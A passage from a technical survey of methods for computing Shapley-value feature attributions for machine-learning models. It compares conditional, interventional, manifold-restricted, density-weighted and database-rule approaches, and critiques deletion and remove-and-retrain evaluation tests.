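| Tree-path, $x_1$ at the top | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Tree-path, $x_2$ at the top | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

With $x_1$ at the top, knowing $x_1=1$ leads to a branch where 40 of the 50 rows have $x_2=1$, which gives the conditional value of 0.8. Knowing only $x_2$ doesn't determine which branch to take at the top split, so the algorithm weights each branch by one half and gets the interventional value of 0.5. Both trees give the same output for every input, but the feature at the top gets three times as much credit as the other.

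By default, recent releases of the SHAP package use the tree-path version for tree models if the user supplies no background data, and the interventional version if the user does. Two analysts explaining the same model can therefore get different kinds of attribution without intending to.

Aas and colleagues ran simulations comparing TreeSHAP with the exact conditional values for boosted trees. With normally distributed features, TreeSHAP was slightly more accurate than interventional attribution when dependence was weak or moderate. In the tests with ten features, it was less accurate when dependence was strong. This surprised them because TreeSHAP was supposed to take some account of dependence.

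### Three and ten features

Aas and colleagues ran simulations with three features, using a linear regression and a set of boosted trees fitted to step functions. For both models, the features were either normal with correlations from 0 to 0.98, skewed with many extreme values, or divided into two clusters.

The normal method was generally the most accurate when the features were normally distributed. For the two-cluster data, the kernel-weighted method from the previous section was better, especially when the clusters were far apart. In the most extreme case, the first and third features were both centred near 10 in one cluster and near −10 in the other, with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster. If the first feature is 12, the third is about 10.4 on average. The normal method predicts about 11.9 because it fits a single line through both clusters.

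The hardest simulation was the earlier one with ten features, which had skewed distributions, and a model made of boosted trees. Interventional attribution and TreeSHAP both had an average error of 1.18. The normal method reduced the error to 0.38 and the copula to 0.53, even though the copula is meant for features like these. The kernel method did better than both, whether used alone or combined with the normal distribution.

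Aas and colleagues used this combination to explain a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the combined method gave a group of related features the largest positive contribution to the predicted risk, while interventional attribution gave the same group the largest negative contribution. They trust the combined method more because of their simulations, but the two methods estimate different quantities, so both results could be accurate.

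### A comparison of six types of estimator

Olsen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these estimators. Most of their simulations used eight normally distributed features, in which features $i$ and $j$ had a correlation of $\rho^{|i-j|}$, with $\rho$ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. At the highest setting, the correlation was 0.9 between neighboring features and 0.48 between the first and last. They used 1,000 training rows and explained 250 predictions. The functions that generated the outcome ranged from a weighted sum of the features to a sum of cosines with added products of pairs.

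They also tested estimators that, like the surrogate, predict the model's output directly from the known features, without modelling the feature distribution. These use either a single regression for all sets of known features or a separate regression for each set. They tried both approaches with, for example, projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves, each a function of a weighted sum of the features.

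The results depended mainly on how strongly the features were related:

- With independent features, conditional trees were often the most accurate, and interventional attribution was close behind. The normal and copula methods led when the outcome was most complex.
- With dependent features, the normal and copula methods were usually the most accurate. For a purely linear model, separate linear regressions did better still.
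- The conditional trees and the autoencoder generally came second under weak and moderate dependence. At $\rho=0.9$, separate projection pursuit regressions overtook them, while interventional attribution was often the worst of all.

The normal method's success is unsurprising because the simulated features were normal. Olsen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with features from the Burr distribution, which is skewed, has many extreme values and allows curved relationships. A method that assumed a Burr distribution performed best, the autoencoder was generally second, and the normal method fell behind. Analysts rarely know the distribution of real data, so the autoencoder's consistency may be more useful than the normal method's better results on normal features.

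For real data, they had to use an indirect score: the squared gap between the model's output and the estimated $\hat v(S)$, averaged over test rows and all sets of known features. It works because

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr]$$

The last term is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means a more accurate $\hat v$. But the size of that term is unknown, so the score can't be used to tell how close even the best estimate is to the truth. The score also evaluates $\hat v$ rather than the attributions, and errors in $\hat v$ may partly cancel when the Shapley formula combines them. In the simulations, the methods ranked in a very similar order by error in $\hat v$ and by error in the attributions.

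| Estimator | Abalone, 7 features, 3,133 rows | Diabetes, 10 features, 332 rows | Red wine, 11 features, 1,349 rows | Census incomes, 14 features, 30,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel-weighted | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | not run |
| Normal | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | not run |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | not run |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | not run |
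| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best separate regression | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |

Interventional attribution did worst by far on the abalone data, which are shellfish body measurements with an average correlation of 0.89. The best results came from separate regressions of the same type as the model being explained. For the wine data, that model was a random forest, and random forests also gave the best estimates. The autoencoder was close to the best on three of the four datasets.

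### When training data are few

The diabetes data cover the same 442 patients that Sundararajan and Najmi used, 332 of them in the training set. The estimators that impose a simple structure did well. Linear regression scored 0.126 and the normal distribution 0.127, while conditional trees, which estimate the structure from the data, scored 0.158. However, the simple assumptions were also close to correct, because the diabetes features look roughly normal and the model was linear in them. We can't tell from this result how these simpler estimators would do on a small dataset with a more complicated structure.

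Olsen and colleagues also repeated their simulations with 100 and 5,000 training rows, and some with 20,000. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, except that interventional attribution did better relative to the others with 100 rows and worse with 5,000 or more. Estimating the dependence between features from only 100 rows adds errors, which cancel out part of the benefit of modelling it. Errors tended to shrink with more data, but Olsen and colleagues warn against comparing them across sample sizes, because the model being explained also changed with the sample size.

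These tests also average results over 250 inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training rows, so few of them were the unusual inputs that give conditional attribution the most trouble. The normal method always gives an answer for an unusual input by extending its straight line, but there are few data nearby to check whether the line still fits.

### The costs of an estimated distribution

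With $d$ features, $v$ has to be estimated for $2^d-2$ sets of features, which excludes the empty and full sets. That is 254 sets for eight features and 16,382 for the 14 features in the census data. Training a separate random forest for each set took 98 days of processor time, and boosted trees took 35 days. Olsen and colleagues considered conditional trees infeasible on these data. The autoencoder, which needed only one network, took five and a half days.

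Generating values also means running the original model many times. In one simulation, explaining 250 predictions with 250 draws per set took almost 16 million runs. The table gives the processor times on a laptop.

| Estimator | Total time for 250 explanations |
|---|---|
| Conditional trees | 14 minutes |
| Interventional | 36 minutes |
| Normal | 37 minutes |
| Autoencoder | 39 minutes |
| Copula | 41 minutes |
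| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Surrogate network from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* | 14 hours |

Nearly all of the normal method's time went into running the model, which was slow. Running a linear model the same number of times takes about three seconds. The surrogate network took 14 hours to train and then less than two seconds to produce all 250 explanations. A fitted feature distribution has an advantage when an analyst has several models to explain, because it doesn't depend on the model and can be reused for all of them.

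Even if the analyst knew the distribution perfectly, exact attributions might be infeasible to compute. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) cites work by Arenas and colleagues showing that exact computation is #P-hard for general models, including neural networks. This means it is at least as hard as counting how many inputs satisfy a logical formula, a problem with no known efficient solution. The connection comes from the efficiency axiom, which says that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its yes-or-no features satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise, and all combinations of features are equally likely. Anyone who could compute the attributions could then calculate the average output, which is the share of inputs that satisfy the formula. Because the features in this example are independent, the difficulty affects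 interventional attribution as well. In practice, analysts use approximations when there are many features.

Errors in the fitted distribution carry over into the attributions, and the size of the effect depends on the model. Suppose two normal features with mean 0 and variance 1 are always equal, but a poorly trained estimator puts their correlation at 0.95. For the input (1,1), the exact conditional attributions are 0.5 each, both for $f=x_1$ and for $h=x_1+10\,(x_1-x_2)$. With the estimated correlation, the attributions for $f$ change only slightly, to 0.525 and 0.475. Those for $h$ become 1.025 and −0.025, because the generated inputs are slightly unrealistic and $h$ is very sensitive to small departures from the data.

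The feature model therefore needs checking too. On the abalone data, the autoencoder's score improved from 1.340 after 200 passes through the training data to 1.182 after 10,000, so stopping early would have given a noticeably worse estimate. Scores also vary with the random starting point of training. Olsen and colleagues trained their own surrogate network ten times from different starting points, on a version of the abalone data that included the animals' sex. The average score was 1.214, but the run in their main comparison had scored 1.192. The autoencoder and the best separate regression scored 1.180 and 1.185, so small differences between the top methods may be due to chance.

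### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model could remove the need to train hundreds of regressions. The best-known example, TabPFN, is a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. Given a table of examples and a new row, it predicts the missing outcome in one step, without further training. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used it to estimate $v(S)$. For each set $S$, they gave TabPFN the values of the features in $S$ for all the training rows, along with the original model's outputs, and had it predict the output for the explained input.

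They repeated the most demanding simulation from the 2023 comparison, with eight features and 1,000 training rows. The normal and copula methods were still the most accurate. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and it was also more accurate than the autoencoder and the conditional trees at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.9. TabPFN took about a minute on a graphics processor.

On the abalone data with sex included, TabPFN lowered the best score from 1.180 to 1.142 and the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, although the times aren't directly comparable because the older one is for an ordinary processor. Olsen and Christensen report that TabPFN did slightly worse than tree-based regressions on the wine and census data, where the models to be explained make sudden jumps. "Slightly" is fair for the census data (0.029 against 0.026) but understates the difference on the wine data, where the best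 version of TabPFN scored 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forests and 0.145 for interventional attribution. TabPFN made up only about a fifth of the difference between interventional attribution and the best estimate.

There is less evidence on small samples. Olsen and Christensen also ran the simulation with 100 training rows and say that the overall conclusions were similar, but they don't show the results. On the diabetes data, their smallest real dataset, TabPFN scored 0.125 and linear regression scored 0.126 in two seconds.

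Olsen and Christensen also tried to avoid making separate predictions for every set by giving TabPFN the complete training rows and marking the unknown features of the explained input as missing. This worked badly. On the abalone data without the sex feature, one version scored 6.5, compared with about 1.14 for separate predictions. They suspect that TabPFN saw few tables with whole columns missing in training. Including examples with missing features in the table helped a great deal, but the results were still mostly worse than with separate predictions.

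Other researchers have trained foundation models to produce attributions directly. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduced ShapPFN, which computes attributions along with its own predictions. It took 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, a standard method of approximating Shapley values. The two methods' attributions agreed closely ($R^2=0.963$). But KernelSHAP treats the features as independent, so this result shows that ShapPFN's attributions are close to interventional ones, not that it handles dependence between features.

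ExplainerPFN estimates Shapley values without access to the model, using only a table of inputs and the model's output for each one. To train it, Fonseca and Stoyanovich generated synthetic datasets from random causal graphs. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, calculated the network's Shapley values, and trained ExplainerPFN to predict these from the inputs and outputs. They report that it is about as accurate as methods that learn from two to ten examples of a model's real Shapley values.

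Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so ExplainerPFN gives an average over the kinds of model in its training data. Having the outputs for every realistic input would remove this ambiguity for exact conditional attributions, but not for interventional ones, as $f$ and $h$ show. Fonseca and Stoyanovich define their target as conditional, but they calculated the training values with SHAP, whose standard methods are interventional. One of their corrections also assumes independent features. If the training values were interventional, ExplainerPFN could match them closely without estimating conditional attributions accurately.

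## Limiting or weighting the queries by how realistic they are

Modeling the feature distribution more accurately improves answers to the conditional question, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know what happens when someone sets one input and leaves the others unchanged. Several methods keep that interventional question and discount the spliced inputs that look unrealistic.

### Averaging only over plausible inputs

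Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed throwing away every spliced input that falls outside a region $Z$ of plausible data. For inputs typed into a program, their value function is

$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr)}$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the spliced input lies in $Z$ and 0 otherwise. They call the method ManifoldShap. In the bank example, if only the age of 24 is known, we set every other applicant's age to 24, discard those who now have thirty years in the job, and average the model's output over the rest.

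This still differs from conditional attribution. Suppose the region allows a 24-year-old to have up to eight years in the job. Applicants with seven or eight years then count as heavily as they do in the whole population, although few real 24-year-olds have worked anywhere that long. Taufiq and colleagues prove that no other distribution confined to $Z$ is closer to the interventional one, with distance measured as the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

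The analyst has to estimate $Z$, and the paper offers two main ways to do so. One is to alter randomly chosen features in real rows and train a classifier to tell the altered rows from the real ones. The classifier's score can then replace the 0 or 1 in the formula. The other is to estimate the density $p(x)$, which is high where data are common, and keep all inputs whose density is above a threshold. Since typical densities vary between datasets, the analyst chooses what share of the data the region should contain, such as 99.9%, and sets the threshold from the estimated densities of held-out rows. With 1,000 held-out rows, a 99.9% threshold depends on only the row with the lowest estimated density.

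Density estimates also need far more data as features are added. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each training row and adds the bumps up. Taufiq and colleagues show that its squared error shrinks in proportion to $m^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $m$ rows and $d$ features. Halving it takes about three times as many rows with two features, 11 times as many with ten, and 12,000 times as many with 50. They suggest a variational autoencoder when there are many features, but it gives only a lower bound on the density, so the region tends to be too small even when the autoencoder is well trained.

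Sparse data cause a second difficulty, because the method can only explain inputs that lie in $Z$. If $Z$ holds 99.9% of the data, the method cannot explain predictions for the most unusual applicants, about one in a thousand. For applicants just inside the boundary, most spliced rows may fall outside it. If only 5 of 100 spliced rows fall inside $Z$, $v(S)$ is the average of five predictions.

### Which axioms survive

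Linearity holds if every model uses the same region. Efficiency holds with a slightly different total: the attributions add up to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X\in Z]$, the prediction minus the average prediction inside the region. Two features with equal values get equal credit if swapping them leaves the model, the density and the region unchanged.

The guarantee for unused features is much weaker. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero attribution if the region $Z$ is a box, meaning that it limits each feature separately, and the unused feature never leaves its own limits. The feature then has no influence on whether an input counts as plausible. But this means the region can't exclude unrealistic combinations that involve the feature, even though excluding such combinations is often the reason for having a region.

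The example of two features that are always equal doesn't meet the conditions. The plausible region contains only (0,0) and (1,1), the same inputs that the conditional method uses. The attributions are therefore the conditional ones, 0.25 and 0.25, for both $f=x_1$ and $h=x_1+10\,(x_1-x_2)$. Limiting the queries to this region removes the arbitrary 5.5 and −5 for $h$, but it also gives credit to $x_2$ for $f$, which doesn't use $x_2$.

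Taufiq and colleagues defend such credit by noting that there is always another function that agrees with the model inside the region but depends on the "unused" feature outside it. If only behavior inside the region counts, we can't tell the two functions apart, so giving the feature zero credit would be misleading. This is a fair reason to doubt the zero, but it doesn't determine how large the credit should be.

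With weaker dependence, the credit can even exceed the conditional credit. For example, the decision-tree data has 100 rows, with 40 each of (0,0) and (1,1) and ten each of the other two combinations. The model is now $f=x_1$, and the explained input is again (1,1).

| Method | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for unused $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Region with all four combinations | 0.50 | 0 |
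| Region with only (0,0) and (1,1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A density threshold just below 0.1 gives the interventional answer, and one just above 0.1 makes the features look like exact copies of each other. The conditional answer lies between the two because it weights the rarer combinations by how often they occur.

### Tests of the restricted method

In their main simulation, Taufiq and colleagues used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85, the function $f=x_1$, and a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. They explained 500 inputs and counted how often the unused $x_2$ received more credit, in absolute size, than $x_1$. This never happened with interventional attribution. It happened for 4% of inputs with ManifoldShap and for more than 30% with exact conditional attribution. (The formula for two correlated features implies 32%.)

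They repeated the test with a function that was the same inside the region but also responded to $x_2$ outside it. Interventional attribution now ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. The change couldn't have affected ManifoldShap if all its queries had stayed where the two functions agree. The increase from 4% to 10% therefore suggests that some queries got past the estimated boundary, though sampling error may account for part of the increase.

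ManifoldShap still worked with hundreds of features. In simulations with 100, 200 and 500 features, every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, and the function responded strongly to $x_2$ only outside the region. ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first for more than 80% of inputs, while interventional attribution ranked $x_2$ first for more than 90%.

ManifoldShap did less well when the region was thin. With two features and the function $f=x_1$, raising the correlation to 0.99 made its credits for $x_2$ spread out about as widely as the conditional credits. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail this way. In another simulation, the data followed a narrow sine curve, and they shrank the region to exclude 10%, 15% and then 20% of the data. The credits for the unused feature spread out at each step, and at 20% they no longer centred on zero.

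Like Janzing and colleagues, Taufiq and colleagues used the interventional attribution as the ground truth, so conditional attribution was bound to score worse. They also specified the functions by hand instead of training them. The results show how much the method could help if a model behaved strangely outside the data, but not how often trained models behave that way.

### Multiplying the output by the density

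A sharp boundary treats an input just inside it as fully plausible and one just outside as worthless. Yeh and colleagues proposed a gradual version called Joint Baseline Shapley. It fills the unknown features from a fixed reference input $x'$, as baseline attribution does, and multiplies the model's output by the density of the resulting input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

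If hardly any data lie near the spliced input, $p$ is close to zero, so the model's output there has little effect. A second version averages the product of $p$ and the model's output over many reference inputs.

They derive the formula from axioms about the value function, which differ from the usual ones because most of them refer to the density as well as the model:

- Linearity: a weighted sum of models, or of densities, gives the same weighted sum of value functions.
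- Symmetry: if the model, the density, the explained input and the reference all treat two features alike, so does $v$.
- Unused feature: revealing a feature leaves $v$ unchanged if neither the model nor the density depends on it.
- Empty set: $v(\emptyset)$ depends only on the output and density at the reference input.
- Efficiency: $v(N)-v(\emptyset)=f(x)\,p(x)-f(x')\,p(x')$.
- Relevance: $v(S)$ depends only on inputs that share the known values $x_S$.
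- Robustness: if two models differ by at most $\epsilon/p(x)$ at every input $x$, their value functions differ by at most a constant times $\epsilon$.

According to their theorem, the product of output and density is the only value function that satisfies all seven. They add that the proof doesn't need efficiency. But doubling the product gives a value function that satisfies the other six, so efficiency is needed at least to fix the scale.

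The theorem is less persuasive because some of its axioms nearly assume the conclusion. The efficiency axiom already contains the product $f(x)\,p(x)$. Linearity in the density rules out conditional attribution because that method divides by the probability of the known values, but the axiom is not evidence that dividing is a mistake. The robustness axiom is easier to justify on its own, because Yeh and colleagues found that attributions from the older methods, both conditional and interventional, can shift when a model changes only where data are rare.

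As an example of the weighting, consider the two equal features with (0,0) as the reference and $f=x_1$. The two real inputs each have probability 0.5, and the other two have probability zero.

| Known features | Input | Output | Probability | Density-weighted $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | (1,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

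Whichever feature is added second contributes the whole 0.5, so each feature gets 0.25. Plain baseline attribution gives them 1 and 0. Under perfect dependence, both the region and the density weighting therefore give half of the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

The density-weighted credits are also hard to interpret because they no longer add up to a difference between predictions. The model outputs 1 for the explained input and 0 for the reference, but the credits add up to 0.5, the difference between the weighted outputs. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a score of 1, and two independent binary features have a 20% and a 50% chance of being 1. For the input (1,1) and the reference (0,0), the first feature gets a credit of −0.3 even though neither feature affects the score. The credit is negative because the value 1 is less common than 0 for that feature.

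Taufiq and colleagues give an example in which the credit goes entirely to the wrong feature. The features are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is $f=e^{x_1^2/2}$. Multiplying by the density gives

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

so $x_1$ cancels out. For all 500 inputs they tested, the version with many references ranked $x_2$ first, although the model uses only $x_1$. ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first for more than 98%. The function is contrived to make the terms cancel, but independent features don't even produce unrealistic combinations, so in this case the weighting caused an error without preventing one.

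### Estimating the density with a classifier

Joint Baseline Shapley needs the density at each spliced input. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier on equal numbers of real rows and artificial ones, which they make by replacing random sets of features with the reference values. They treat every artificial input as equally likely, with some constant density $q$. A perfectly trained classifier gives an input the probability $C(x)$ of being real, where

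$$C(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x)=q\,\frac{C(x)}{1-C(x)}$$

The unknown $q$ only rescales all the attributions. This approach is much easier than sampling from a conditional distribution for every set of known features, and with a single reference input, the model has to run only once per set.

However, the formula is sensitive to small errors when the classifier is confident. Raising $C$ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the estimated density, and a classifier could easily be off by that much where the data has few rows. ManifoldShap is less affected by such errors because it depends only on which side of the boundary an input is on.

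Taufiq and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulation with 50 features, using density estimates of different quality. The function equaled $x_1$ inside the region and also depended on $x_2$ outside it. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which each method ranked $x_1$ first.

| Training of the density model | Squared error of the density | ManifoldShap | Density-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
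| 10 passes through the data | 395.1 | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| 50 passes | 220.0 | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| 200 passes | 63.7 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| Exact density | 0 | 81.0% | 13.1% |

They take this as evidence that density weighting is more sensitive to errors in the density estimate. In this simulation, however, density weighting did badly even with the exact density, and a better estimate didn't help, so most of the problem must come from what the method measures.

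Yeh and colleagues also report that density weighting works well with sparse data. They tested it on $f=10x_1-10x_2$ with the input (3, −3, 10), whose third feature is unused and has an extreme value. The weighted method gave that feature low credit even with ten training rows. But they divided its credit by the average credit of the other two features and counted any ratio of zero or below as ideal. If we use the exact normal density and a reference of (0,0,0), the density is practically zero at every input whose third value is 10. This includes the explained input, so the credits add up to almost zero. The two features that the model uses get equal positive credits, and the unused one gets a negative credit twice as large as either. The ratio is −2, which counts as ideal in their test, but a reader would conclude that the third feature matters most.

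The method's practical advantage on images is its shorter training time. For a neural network that recognised 50 types of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Yeh and colleagues trained the density classifier in 74 seconds and a surrogate for conditional attribution in 2,976. Explaining a single image took about 1,800 seconds with either method, so the time saved in training is less than the time needed to explain two images. The saving would matter more with a larger training set or a faster way of computing the attributions.

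They judged the attributions by deletion, removing the pixels with the most credit first and recording how quickly a score fell. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall and a better result. They averaged the results over 50 images.

| Method | Model's output alone | Output times density |
|---|---|---|
| Density-weighted | 0.549 | 0.207 |
| Plain baseline | 0.504 | 0.270 |
| Conditional, by surrogate | 0.556 | 0.348 |

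The weighted method divides the product of output and density among the pixels, and it was the best at finding pixels that lower this product. It did worse than plain baseline attribution, and about as well as the surrogate, at finding pixels that lower the model's output alone. The plain baseline was therefore the better choice on this test for someone who wants to know only what drove the prediction. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the weighted method picks out pixels that matter both to the prediction and to how realistic the image is. In a photograph of an alligator, for example, it highlighted mainly the head, while the other methods highlighted the whole animal.

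### Rules taken from a database

Some unrealistic combinations break a definite rule, so the analyst can exclude them without estimating a density. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, note that many training tables come from databases with several linked tables. The database may imply, for instance, that age determines life stage or that a person has only one employment status. When an analyst merges the linked tables into one for training, the attribution software loses access to these rules.

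RelShap collects the rules from the database's design, from the query that produced the merged table, and from patterns in the table itself. The user checks them and chooses which to apply. The software then computes attributions as follows:

1. Choose a set of known features.
2. Add every feature whose value the rules determine. If the applicant's age is 35, her life stage must be "middle".
3. Fill the remaining features from other rows, as in interventional attribution.
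4. Save the result, and reuse it for any other set that the rules make equivalent.

In the paper's example of a rejected loan applicant, ordinary SHAP ranked life stage as the top factor, with an attribution of 0.23, after pairing her age of 35 with the life stage "older". RelShap gave life stage an attribution of zero and ranked age as the top factor.

A rule that runs in only one direction leaves some impossible combinations. For example, age determines life stage, but not the reverse. When only the determined feature is known, Lee and colleagues, in a worked example, fill in the determining feature with values from all rows. Applied to age and life stage, this could still produce a person labelled middle-aged with an age of 22, unless another rule limits the ages allowed in each life stage. RelShap can also extract such rules.

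In the example of two equal features, the attributions depend on the direction of the rules. If the only rule is that $x_1$ determines $x_2$, the attributions equal the causal Shapley values for the case where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, which are 0.5 and 0 for $f=x_1$ but 3 and −2.5 for $h$. If each feature determines the other, the calculation uses only realistic inputs, and both models get 0.25 and 0.25. So RelShap, too, gives the unused feature half of the credit once its rules exclude every unrealistic input.

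To test the method against a known answer, Lee and colleagues wrote a function of age and life stage. When the two agree, the function depends only on whether age is above 50. When they disagree, it adds a term that depends on life stage, multiplied by a number between 0 and 10. The researchers measured how many sets of known features led to a combination in which age and life stage disagreed.

| Method | Sets that broke the rule |
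|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional, by estimated distribution | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap always gave age more credit than life stage, regardless of the added term's size. The other three methods ranked life stage first for some applicants, and ordinary SHAP did so more often as the term grew. The test favors RelShap because the function goes wrong only for inputs that break the rule RelShap enforces. It also shows that an estimated region or distribution can allow combinations that a simple rule would exclude.

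The real data had no known answer, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the explanations changed. Across nine datasets, one of them synthetic, 64% to 74% of the sets that standard methods evaluated broke at least one of the basic rules. They compared the top three features with and without these rules, on a scale where 0 means the same three features and 1 means no overlap. The average distance was 0.45, roughly equivalent to replacing one of the three features. They describe the changes as large and systematic, but the average was only 0.06 above the midpoint of their benchmark for random changes in ranking. They ran no study with users.

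RelShap needs no density, but with sparse data it can learn false rules. The software infers that one feature determines another if rows with the same value of the first always have the same value of the second. If only three pairs among 20 applicants have the same age, an unrelated yes-or-no feature that splits people evenly has a one-in-eight chance of matching within all three pairs, and age would then appear to determine it. If every income is unique, income appears to determine everything else. Lee and colleagues warn that false rules found in small datasets would carry over into the explanations, and they rely on the user to remove them.

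An optional mode brings the problem back even when all the rules are correct. It traces each row of the merged table to the original records. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so once her age is known, the software looks up her record and fills in her employment status and total spending. Her age therefore reveals the rest of her record, as in the matching procedure that gives equal credit to features with unique values. With a looser form of this mode, 82% to 93% of the sets broke a rule on the datasets without other kinds of constraint. Some of those "impossible" combinations may describe ordinary people who aren't in the database.

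## Experiments on text and image models, and training models to accept missing features

In a table, we can replace a missing value with another real value, but this is harder with text and images. The features of a text are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tokens from one sentence seldom fit into another. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, gives the example of a film review that begins "most new movies have". A random draw from another review completed it as "most new movies have an extraordinary bore".

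Analysts therefore often delete the words or pixels, or replace them with something that looks neutral to a person, such as a blank or a patch of grey. The replacement may not be neutral to a model. A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, for example, could not have learned that grey means "unknown".

Conditional attribution is also difficult for text and images. Hardly any two reviews share the same eight words in the same positions, so exact matching soon leaves only the input being explained. A second model then has to generate the missing words or pixels. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and each depends on its neighbors and on what the picture shows.

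### Deletion tests

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained image classifier, so researchers often judge explanations with a deletion test, as Yeh and colleagues did for Joint Baseline Shapley on images. A steep fall in the model's output or accuracy as the top-ranked features are deleted counts as a good result. But deleting features produces off-distribution inputs, so the test has the same fault as many of the attributions it checks. The output may fall because important information is gone or because the altered image no longer resembles the training data.

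Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much removing pixels lowers a network's accuracy, with and without retraining. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker who worked with Mentch on permutation.) They used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, which classified 76.68% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so lost information explains only about 13 of the 76 points by which the original network's accuracy fell.

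Their remedy is a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the most credit, for example the top 90%, with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times.

If the method found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. The table shows the average accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, so lower numbers are better.

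| How the pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter that ignores the model | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Two widely used methods did worse than chance. VarGrad, which adds noise to the image 15 times and measures how much the gradient varies, did far better. Part of the poor result comes from the test's ranking, which treats a pixel with a large negative attribution as the least important. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions before ranking, the basic methods slightly outperformed random choice. None of the 18 methods they tested was a Shapley value computed by removing features, so the table is not direct evidence about interventional or conditional attribution.

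### What retraining measures

Remove-and-retrain evaluates new networks, not the one that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the test as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

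When two features are always equal, retraining can hide which one the original model used. For the model $f=x_1$, the interventional attributions are 0.5 and 0. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model uses $x_2$ and is still perfectly accurate, so the test scores the attribution as worthless. Attributions of 0 and 0.5 would get the same score. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy will drop once all the copies are gone. This shows that the features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

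The shape of the removed area can also affect the test's score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when the removed half was scattered random pixels and 28% when it was one random rectangle. The rectangle would therefore get a far better score, even though neither choice used any information about the model.

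They then blurred the attributions from real methods, which makes the removed pixels clump together. Blurring uses only the attributions, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another way of spreading out high values improved the score in 74. This casts some doubt on VarGrad's large lead, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels.

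Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. In some of these datasets, they kept the top pixels instead of removing them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each. Those 120 training runs were too many for ImageNet, so the test used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

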